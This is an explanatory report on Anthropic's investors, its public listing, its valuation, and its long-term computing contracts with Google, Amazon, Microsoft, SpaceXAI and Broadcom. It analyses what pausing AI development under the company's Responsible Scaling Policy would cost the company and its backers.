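# Anthropic's investors, computing contracts and revenue growth: what a pause would cost and whether the company could afford one

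## What would it mean for Anthropic to pause, and why does money come into it?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. It sells businesses, programmers and individual subscribers access to Claude, a family of AI models used as a chatbot, a programmer's assistant and an agent that carries out long jobs with little supervision. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, founded the company with five others. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 19, 2026, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*.

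Anthropic's leaders think the technology they sell could do catastrophic harm. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026). The company therefore needs some idea of when it would pause.

A pause would cost money, though. Training an AI model takes a very large amount of computing, and running it for customers takes more with every request. Anthropic has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars for the capacity to do both. It has also told investors that its success depends in large part on having the best models (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). A pause would interrupt work on the models whose revenue is supposed to pay for those commitments.

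### The rule Anthropic has set itself

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary set of rules for the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without such safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

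Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, obliges the company to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that can replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has catastrophic risk under control, but the duty lapses once it no longer believes that its lead is significant. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument. It must then match their safeguards, and delay until it does. Neither duty applies if even one competitor at that level cannot make that argument. In other cases, the policy says only that Anthropic would "strongly consider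 pausing", so it does not bind the company to stop while its rivals carry on.

Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone is that a careful developer who does so lets the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a serious argument, but it also suits Anthropic's financial interests.

The "highly capable" level is no longer far off. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the policy's threshold for automated research, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares that statement with a company document dated one day earlier, in which Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. Meeting the threshold does not in itself require a pause. At that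 point, Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work, have AI search the logs for threats, and pursue ambitious security research. The clear-lead clause looks hard to trigger at the moment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes a third quarter in which Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and other rivals.

### What exactly would stop

"Pause" can mean several quite different acts, and they do not cost the same.

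Anthropic could stop training stronger models and keep selling Claude, so subscriptions and usage fees would keep coming in. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post, remarks rather sourly that a halt in development is convenient for a company whose billions in revenue would continue through it. That is right for the first months, but Anthropic could later lose income as customers leave for a competitor's better model. The obvious saving would be the computing power used for training, but Anthropic cannot simply hand back capacity it has promised to pay for. It might use some of the idle chips to serve customers, and so rent less extra capacity at short notice.

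Anthropic is now holding back finished models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote on November 30, 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Neither of the policy's two duties to delay obviously applies, so this pause looks discretionary. The company has already paid to train a finished model, so by holding it back, it gives up the income the model would have added, while older models continue to sell. A hold on release also need not slow research, because staff can use an unreleased model internally. The policy has separate reporting rules for such models.

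Withdrawing a model already on sale does the quickest damage. Fees for that model stop at once, its users switch to an older Claude or a competitor, and Anthropic still pays rent on the idle chips that served them. The nearest precedent came on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models. An essay from that month, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, contrasts this with a "governed" pause, which would apply to the next model before its release, under a rule the company had accepted in advance.

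Anthropic could also slow down, which is a vaguer option, and outsiders might not notice a mild slowdown. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic treated the speed of research as a policy question separate from the safeguards on any one model in a roadmap of October 19, 2026, and it plans a framework on the subject by January 15, 2027. Existing sales would continue during a slowdown, but each new model and its income would arrive later, and the company would pay salaries and computing bills for longer per model.

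All of these depend heavily on what other developers do. In a lone pause, with Anthropic's rivals carrying on, customers could keep comparing Claude with newer models, and Mills points out that they can cut their usage fairly quickly. In a shared pause, with the leading developers stopping together by agreement or by law, customers would have no newer model to switch to. Anthropic has mostly argued for a shared pause. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company suggested the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided that its global peers agreed and there was some way to enforce it. Mowshowitz reads the share filing the same way, as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in on its own but that the rest has to apply across the industry. A shared pause would do much more to protect Anthropic's sales than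 to ease its obligations to suppliers, whose contracts would not change because OpenAI had stopped too.

The cost of a pause also depends on its length, and a year would probably cost more than twelve times as much as a month. A pause of a few weeks may fit within the usual gap between two releases, so income would fall only slightly. If Anthropic alone paused for a year, rivals could release several new models, customers would decide whether to renew, and Anthropic would have to make payments it had planned around growing sales.

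### Some terms from the accounts

Run-rate revenue is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year. A shop that takes $1,000 in June has a run rate of $12,000, even if it closes in July. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed a run rate of $47 billion in May 2026, compared with actual revenue of $10 billion for the previous year. The measure is useful for a business growing this fast, because last year's total quickly goes out of date. But it predicts a year's revenue only if sales continue, which a pause would put in doubt.

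A minimum commitment, also called take-or-pay, is a sum that the buyer owes whether or not it uses what it ordered. If a company reserves $10 million of computing a month and uses $4 million, it still owes $10 million. Anthropic has contracts of this sort, and Mills cites the company's own warnings that missing certain obligations could put it in default on others, force it to repay debts early and endanger its access to computing.

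When a customer signs such a contract, the seller counts the part it has not yet delivered as backlog. A cloud company that has delivered $10 million of a $50 million order has $40 million in backlog. Much of what Anthropic will owe therefore appears as expected income at other companies, which have their own shareholders.

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. If an investor lends $100 and the company's value then triples, the investor can take shares worth $300 instead of repayment. The increase is good for both the company and the investor, but the accounts may show it as a loss because the company's obligation to the investor has grown by $200.

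That is a loss on paper, whereas a $200 electricity bill is a loss of cash. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of it consisted of non-cash charges for changes in value, according to Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026). Mowshowitz attributes the loss to the revaluing of notes as the company's worth rose, and puts cash flow for the same six months at positive $3.9 billion. The $80.7 billion loss is therefore not proof that Anthropic could not survive a pause.

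Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's two main explanations: $5.0 billion for computing on short-term contracts, which is a cash cost, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

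### The prospectus, and how far to trust it

Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's finances comes from its prospectus, the description of itself that a company must give investors before it first sells them shares. In the United States, a company files its prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, in a registration statement on Form S-1. Anthropic filed its first public version on October 26, 2026 and amended it on November 2 and November 10. The final prospectus is dated November 18. In the October version, Anthropic left the total of its computing commitments blank, and its accounts ended in June. The November 2 amendment added the total and the third quarter, though the interim accounts are unaudited.

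The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has judged the document's accuracy. The document has legal weight because the company can be held liable for errors in it. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue the company if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would care about it. The buyers do not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them. The test applies to the text as it stood when the registration took effect, which is one good reason to prefer the latest version of any figure.

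The same liability makes the warnings defensive. A company that described a danger in advance can cite the warning in court if the danger arrives, so its lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. Mills gives the length of Anthropic's risk section as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for the one in Meta's IPO filing. Mowshowitz worked through Anthropic's filing and found much of it repetitive boilerplate. A warning about some harm to Anthropic's business is therefore weak evidence that the company thinks the harm is likely.

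Changes in the wording can be more informative. Zinner compared three versions of one warning. In October Anthropic wrote that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration in its own research until afterwards. Within a week, on November 2, it added that this had already happened.

Even a perfectly honest prospectus could not show how much harm a pause might prevent, although its accounts could help to estimate what a pause would cost shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, rightly complains that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors.

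They also don't show what people at the company would do. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the safety case is adequate and development can go ahead. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and elect most of the directors. The two questions are therefore whether Anthropic could pay for a pause and whether the people who decide would choose one.

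## Who has invested in Anthropic, and what would they lose in a pause?

Amazon and Google own more of Anthropic than anyone else. They also rent it computing power, sell Claude to their own cloud customers for a fee, and build competing AI models. A pause would affect them through all of these ties, but it would affect a programmer with stock options or a saver who bought in November mainly through the share price.

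### From loans to a listing

Amazon first invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic in September 2023, then another $2.75 billion in March 2024. It received interest-free notes that convert into shares at prices fixed years ago. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives those prices as about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, depending on the year. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83, and at that price each dollar lent at $2.09 converts into almost $40 of stock. Google's financing also dates from agreements in 2023 and 2024, and part of its stake comes from notes it has converted.

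The later rounds were much bigger. Investors put in $13 billion in September 2025, at a valuation of $183 billion, and $30 billion in February 2026, at $380 billion. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google agreed that spring to buy another $10 billion of shares and Amazon another $5 billion. Google also agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, and Amazon up to $15 billion more, if Anthropic meets certain conditions. A round in May brought in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. PitchBook (2026) put the total capital at $126.8 billion by mid-year.

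The listing nearly matched all of that at once. The public offering sold 1.127 billion shares and raised $93.5 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). About $2.0 billion of that went to existing holders who sold shares, and the rest went to the company. Seven suppliers bought a further $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price in a private sale, so Anthropic took in about $117.6 billion in total. Some reports put the offering at $81 billion because they leave out 147 million extra shares that the banks had an option to buy.

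| Date | Event | Money raised | Value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Private round | $13bn | $183bn |
| February 2026 | Private round | $30bn | $380bn |
| May 2026 | Private round | $65bn | $965bn |
| November 18, 2026 | Listing priced at $83 a share | $119.5bn, including the private sale | $1.1tn on issued shares, $1.5tn fully diluted |
| November 19, 2026 | First close, just over $97 | none | $1.3tn issued, about $1.75tn fully diluted |
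| December 3, 2026 | Share price of $119.68 | none | about $1.6tn issued, $2.2tn fully diluted |

### Why one share price gives two valuations

Bhuiyan (2026) used the lower of two common figures for Anthropic's value in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed $1.27 trillion on the same day, directly above a headline about a $1.5 trillion company. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO* that the lower figure counts fewer shares because it leaves out stock options and restricted stock. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and restricted stock becomes the employee's property only after a condition is met, usually a period of service.

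Both share counts follow from the published figures. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the company, so there are about 13.3 billion issued shares. They are worth $1.1 trillion at $83 each and $1.3 trillion at $97. The $1.5 trillion valuation at $83 implies about 18 billion shares, including those that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

The issued share count is the right one for the ownership percentages in this section. The fully diluted count is better for comparison with May, because private valuations usually include promised shares. On a fully diluted basis, excluding the new cash, investors in November valued the existing business about 43% more highly than investors in May did.

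The share price has moved a great deal since. It reached $115.10 on the first morning and closed just over $97, with the market at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The following week it fell as low as $73.85, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives the latest price, a close of $119.68 on December 3. The article was published at about 1 p.m. New York time, before trading ended, so the true close may differ a little. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report, also puts the shares at an all-time high that day.

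Anthropic's shareholders have already been through a 36% fall from peak to trough, in about a week, for reasons that had little to do with a pause. Technology shares were falling generally, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, attributes part of the November sell-off to fears of stricter regulation after the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections.

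Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on November 30, the day Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, and another 12% over the next three days. Investors clearly did not sell off the stock in response, but this single case is weak evidence of how the market treats a pause, because the shares were already recovering and the hold did not affect existing sales.

### What each backer put in and holds

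The two largest stakes come from the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders' holding comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The last column shows each holding multiplied by the December 3 price.

| Holder | Put in | Holds | At $83 | At $119.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $18bn | 1.94bn shares (14.6%) | $161bn | $232bn |
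| Google | about $33bn | 1.77bn shares (13.4%) | $147bn | $212bn |
| Seven founders | founding stake | 1.67bn shares (12.6%) | $139bn | $200bn |
| Buyers in the public offering | $93.5bn | 1.13bn shares (8.5%) | $93.5bn | $135bn |
| Nvidia (private sale only) | $10bn | 0.12bn shares (0.9%) | $10bn | $14bn |
| AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC (private sale only) | $6bn together | 0.07bn shares (0.5%) | $6bn | $9bn |

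EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon's own quarterly filing lists the same $18 billion. But the table understates what Amazon has at stake, because an ownership cap currently stops Amazon from converting all of its notes into shares. If it converted the rest, it would own 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of Anthropic, and the additional shares would be worth $128 billion at the listing price. Zinner puts the unconverted notes at $6.2 billion in the October filing. If the shares became worthless, Amazon could claim only that amount as a lender, so the notes protect very little of their current value.

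Google's $33 billion includes the $10 billion it spent in the November private sale. Microsoft and Nvidia had already announced investments in November 2025, of up to $5 billion from Microsoft and up to $10 billion from Nvidia, but the table includes only their purchases at the listing.

Nobody has published a total for employees' holdings, but the share counts allow a rough estimate. The fully diluted count exceeds the issued count by about 4.8 billion shares, of which Amazon's notes may account for 1.5 billion. Most of the other 3.3 billion should be options and restricted stock. At $83 each, those 3.3 billion shares would be worth about $270 billion, before subtracting what option holders must pay for their shares. Employees also own some of the shares already issued.

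### What a fall in the share price would take

Take a holder with 12% of the issued shares, which is close to what the founders own together. At $119.68 a share:

- The whole company is worth about $1.59 trillion, and 12% of it is worth $190 billion.
- A 10% fall takes $19 billion from that holder.
- A 30% fall takes $57 billion.

Amazon owns a little more, so it would lose $23 billion if the shares fell 10% and $70 billion if they fell 30%. Nobody knows how far they would fall in a pause. A short hold on one model might barely affect the share price, but a year-long pause by Anthropic alone could easily lower it by more than 30%, because the price depends on growth that would be going to rivals.

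Amazon has invested about $9 for each Anthropic share it now owns, and Google about $19. Anthropic's share price would have to fall by more than 90% before Amazon's stake was worth less than it invested, and by about 84% before Google's was. In a smaller fall, each would lose only part of its large gain.

The suppliers and savers who paid $83 a share have much smaller gains to absorb a fall in the price. If the shares fell 30% from $119.68, they would roughly break even, while someone who bought on December 3 would lose $36 a share. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors. The shares are also about to enter the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies. Funds that track the index will have to buy them, so some of the loss would fall on people who hold those funds and never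 chose to invest in Anthropic.

Restricted stock falls in line with the share price, but stock options lose a larger percentage of their value. If an employee can buy shares at $50 when the market price is $83, each option would bring in $33 if exercised immediately. After a 30% fall, the share is worth about $58 and the option brings in $8, about three-quarters less. An employee may also have most of their wealth in the company that pays their salary, so a much smaller loss could matter more to them than a $70 billion loss would to Amazon.

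### How Anthropic's shares affect Amazon's and Google's profits

Between January and September 2026, Amazon's stakes in private companies, mainly Anthropic, added $62.9 billion to its reported profits, according to Lichtenberg. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon gained $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter, after a new funding round and the conversion of some notes. A company typically raises the recorded value of its shares in a private company when somebody else pays a higher price for such shares.

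Alphabet, Google's parent company, has had even larger swings. *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's results, gives a second-quarter gain of $99 billion on SpaceX, Anthropic and other holdings. Lichtenberg puts Alphabet's gain on its private stake at $117 billion, all on paper because Alphabet has not sold the shares.

Those gains can reverse quickly. In the third quarter Alphabet lost $8.66 billion on its shareholdings, after gaining $10.73 billion a year earlier. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives this as the main reason net income fell 24% while operating income, the profit from running the business, rose 30%. Amazon's net income fell slightly in the same quarter. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports that the company attributed the fall to the comparison with 2025, when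 its income included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic.

Now that Anthropic has a public share price, its investors can expect the recorded value of their stakes to change more often, because American companies generally include rises and falls in listed shares in each quarter's profit. Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $28.1 billion for the third quarter. Other things equal, a $70 billion loss on Anthropic in a similar quarter would give it a pre-tax loss of about $42 billion, even if its shops and data centres earned as much as before.

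### How much of the cloud companies' future income comes from Anthropic

Anthropic's suppliers also count on its future payments. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a backlog of $578 billion at the end of September, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), an account of Amazon's call with investors. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, which would be 19% of the backlog if all of it were included. The real share could be lower, because Amazon has already delivered some of the capacity, or higher if Anthropic has ordered more than the minimum.

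Anthropic's share of Google's cloud backlog is harder to estimate. Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts the backlog in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and notes that suppliers' filings include the largest Anthropic contracts only as part of a total. The $121.3 billion would be about 30% of a $400 billion backlog and 20% of a $600 billion one.

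Amazon's minimum averages $11 billion a year, about 6% of AWS's current annual sales rate of $184 billion. Google's averages about $16.5 billion a year, or 13% of Google Cloud's annual sales at its third-quarter pace. Actual payments may well be lower at first and higher later. In the October filing, Microsoft's minimum was a total of $44.9 billion through May 2033.

Anthropic would still owe the minimums during a pause, so a pause would not eliminate this backlog. The suppliers would first lose sales above the minimums. They would lose the minimum payments only if Anthropic ran short of money or persuaded them to accept less.

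### Why a supplier that owns shares can lose twice

If Anthropic stopped training for a year and customers started to leave, Amazon's shares in Anthropic would lose value, Anthropic would rent less extra capacity from AWS, and Amazon would collect smaller fees on sales of Claude. Lichtenberg reports that cloud marketplaces handled about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If Anthropic missed its payments, its shares would probably be collapsing at the same time. An investor who wants to spread its risks would not normally want its largest customer to also be one of its largest shareholdings.

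Alphabet also owns shares in SpaceX, whose AI business rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic. Zinner puts that rent at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, and either side can cancel in 2027. If Anthropic cancelled, Alphabet could lose money on its SpaceX shares as well.

Anthropic's computing suppliers would still have their own bills to pay during a pause. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's quarterly filing, some of them running past 2031. Amazon plans capital spending of $220 billion this year, mostly for AI data centres, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Neither company can undo its spending on finished data centres if a customer needs less computing.

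The cloud companies could look for other customers, though. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers were taking AI capacity almost as fast as the company could install it. He had an interest in making demand sound strong, but AWS sales did grow 39% in the quarter. If Anthropic paused alone, its rivals might gladly rent the capacity it gave up. The cloud companies would find it much harder to replace the income if those rivals paused too, because they would also have spare training capacity.

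Amazon and Google are also hedged because they both sell models that compete with Claude. Some customers who left Claude would go to Google's Gemini. Amazon sells many companies' models through a service called Bedrock, so it would keep any customer who switched from Claude to another model there. Jassy expects six to eight comparable leading models to coexist within two or three years.

### Lenders and chip makers

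Broadcom leases AI equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent this way and left it outstanding for three years, it would owe about $1.3 billion. That is a good return for Broadcom if Anthropic thrives, but if a long pause damaged Anthropic's business, Broadcom would still be waiting to be paid for equipment it had already supplied.

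Nvidia, AMD, Micron and TSMC depend on Anthropic less directly. Cloud companies buy many of the chips and rent them out, so a chip maker has often been paid before Anthropic trains anything, but a pause would threaten future orders. Nvidia would lose $3 billion on its $10 billion purchase if the shares fell 30% from the listing price, and a general slowdown in orders for AI chips could cost it far more.

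### Could the largest backers bear it?

Amazon and Alphabet could probably absorb a loss on Anthropic. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion of cash in the year to September, so a $70 billion paper loss on Anthropic would equal about five months of that. Alphabet's operating income was $40.58 billion in the third quarter. After it published those results, its market value fell by more than $500 billion, according to ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли* (2026). That is more than twice the value of its stake in Anthropic at the December 3 price.

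Amazon and Alphabet are weaker when measured by cash after capital spending. Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than it brought in over the year to September. Alphabet's shortfall was $9.1 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Either company could sell Anthropic shares to help pay for data centres, and a pause would reduce the price it could get for them. Both would still have large, profitable businesses to borrow against, unlike an employee with underwater options.

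## What must Anthropic pay for computing power if it stops training?

If Anthropic ended a training run tomorrow, it would owe the same rent for computing power next month. A pause would lower the bill only if Anthropic could get out of a contract or persuade a supplier to accept less money. Otherwise, it would have to find another use for the chips.

Anthropic put its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, in its amendment of November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The largest contracts make up about $558 billion of that. The table gives their terms as of the November 2 amendment, except for the chip lease total, which comes from a confidential draft prospectus that Reuters reported on in September.

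| Supplier | Sum | Term | If Anthropic uses less | How the contract can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | at least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the shortfall | Serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays the shortfall | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | It still owes the minimum | Serious breach by Microsoft; Anthropic can also cancel undelivered capacity |
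| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5bn | May 2026 into 2029 | It pays until notice runs out | 90 days' notice from either side, starting in early 2027 |
| Chip leases involving Broadcom | $161.2bn | five years | It still owes the rent | Default only |

### Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Anthropic has promised the three big cloud companies a total of $276.2 billion. If it spends less than its agreed minimum with Google or Amazon, it must make up the shortfall with a payment called a "true-up" (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

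The cost of a short pause depends on when the supplier calculates the shortfall. If Google calculates it only at the end of the contract, Anthropic could use very little for a year, catch up later and owe no shortfall payment. If Google calculates it every year, Anthropic would pay for the idle capacity within months. Zinner mentions adjustments and exceptions to both calculations. Spread evenly, the three minimums come to about $34 billion a year, but that's only a rough guide to what Anthropic would pay during a one-year pause.

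Anthropic can leave any of the three contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and then fails to fix it. A change in Anthropic's plans, such as a decision to stop training, does not give it the right to leave.

The Microsoft contract also lets Anthropic exit its commitment to any blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were running late. The contract began only last month, so this exit could save Anthropic a lot if it covers everything Microsoft has yet to deliver. Zinner describes it more narrowly, as covering capacity "never delivered", which would mean Anthropic could use it only where Microsoft had failed to deliver.

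The minimums have also grown. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that the confidential draft listed minimums of $111.1 billion for Google and $31.4 billion for Microsoft. Sina Finance's *Anthropic 新增约 100 亿美元微软、谷歌云算力采* (2026) reports that the November 10 filing disclosed about $10 billion of new commitments to the two companies through 2033. ServerNews' *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд* (2026) puts Microsoft's part at $4.3 billion, which would bring the minimum owed to Microsoft to about $49.2 billion. Anthropic's overall total rose by only $5.5 billion between the two November amendments, so the total in the first amendment probably already included some of the $10 billion.

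### SpaceXAI

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, are the easiest of its large computing contracts to leave. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic signed a series of them between May and October 2026 for capacity on Nvidia chips. Anthropic would pay the full $120.5 billion only if both sides kept the contracts going into 2029.

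The two agreements have initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Once an agreement's initial period ends, either company can end it on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculate that Anthropic could leave the first by early April and the second by the end of May.

The rent should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December. If Anthropic decided today to leave as early as possible, it would pay at most $18.6 billion from December through May. Capacity it has already used would probably add about $10 billion, so it would avoid roughly $90 billion of the $120.5 billion.

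Anthropic may want to leave its SpaceX contract anyway. It told investors that the $5.0 billion of short-term computing it bought in the third quarter cost significantly more than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts, but it did not name the seller. SpaceX earned $5.028 billion that quarter from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, so Anthropic may well have bought all of this computing from SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would give up SpaceXAI's capacity first.

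Because of the notice period, cancelling this contract would not help in a short pause. If Anthropic paused for three months and gave notice on the first day, the rent would stop at about the time it wanted to resume training, and it would then have to find replacement chips while they were scarce. SpaceXAI can also give notice, and if it did so during a pause, Anthropic could lose capacity it was using to serve customers.

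### The chips Anthropic leases with Broadcom's help

Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had signed an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of tensor processing unit (TPU) capacity, starting in 2027. TPUs are Google's AI chips, which Broadcom helps develop. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

The main five-year lease commits Anthropic to $125.2 billion of rent, before interest. The confidential draft put the total for all the Broadcom-related leases at $161.2 billion, and the other $36 billion or so probably comes from an earlier deal. According to Epoch AI, a research group, investors lent $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, which Anthropic committed to lease for five years. Broadcom backs $30 billion of that debt.

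Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes another deal of this kind. A new company created for the deal will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom has promised to support the chips' value up to the amount owed to the lenders who are repaid first. If Anthropic stopped paying and the used chips were worth too little to repay those lenders, Broadcom might have to cover part of the loss.

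The new company spends the $63 billion on chips and recovers it through Anthropic's rent, so treating it as a further Anthropic debt would count the same chips twice. But the arrangement makes it hard for Anthropic to get easier lease terms, because the company needs the rent to repay the lenders who financed the chips.

### How the Broadcom notes stand in for rent

Rijo describes, from the published agreement, how Broadcom's $42 billion of notes replace cash rent. The mechanism works roughly like this:

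1. Each quarter, a subsidiary of Anthropic owes Broadcom a fee under the equipment lease.
2. Anthropic issues a note for some or all of the fee. Broadcom does not hand over any cash, because the agreement allows the notes to be used only against the rent.
3. The note settles the fee, and Anthropic now owes Broadcom that amount as a loan.
4. The loan grows with each quarter's interest until the note falls due or turns into shares.

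The notes could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion lease, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Anthropic would still have to pay the other $83 billion in cash. Broadcom may bring in a financing partner for the notes. Anthropic did not expect to sell any of them before its shares were listed.

The normal interest rate of 9% seems ordinary for a loan to Anthropic without a guarantor. Semafor reported that lenders on the earlier chip deal wanted 8.75% to 9% for the part of the debt that relied on Anthropic alone, and 4.75% to 5% for the part Broadcom backed.

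If Anthropic issues a note during a "Breach Period" under the agreement, the interest rate is 13%. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.47 billion in three years, instead of $1.3 billion.

Which breaches count depends on how the agreement defines a Breach Period. The name suggests that Anthropic must have broken some obligation, and stopping a training run while paying the rent on time doesn't seem to break one. Missing payments would be far more dangerous. Anthropic warned investors that certain payment or performance defaults could make much of the lease due at once and could also limit its use of the notes to cover those payments, so it might lose access to the notes when it was short of cash. Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and may have to add more.

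### Capacity that may never arrive

Several other contracts depend on things that have not happened yet. Lambda, a small cloud company backed by Nvidia, agreed in the summer to supply Anthropic with computing power for six years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia*. Lambda then missed a deadline to secure the lease on a site, so Anthropic now has the right to cancel $34.9 billion of it. Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it did not currently intend to do so.

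Nscale, another small cloud company, has a contract worth up to $44.6 billion. The company has promised its "best efforts" to raise the money to build the capacity. Patience, who writes about the AI industry, noted on November 19 that Nscale had not yet found it. AMD has agreed to supply capacity that Anthropic expects to cost more than $20 billion, but the deal depends on terms such as price and financing.

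Small suppliers may struggle to meet these conditions. Patience points out that the unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, a much better-known company in the same business, yield around 15%. Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies that depend on AI data centres. He has a reason to disparage smaller cloud providers because he sells Anthropic competing capacity, but the bond yields are consistent with his claim.

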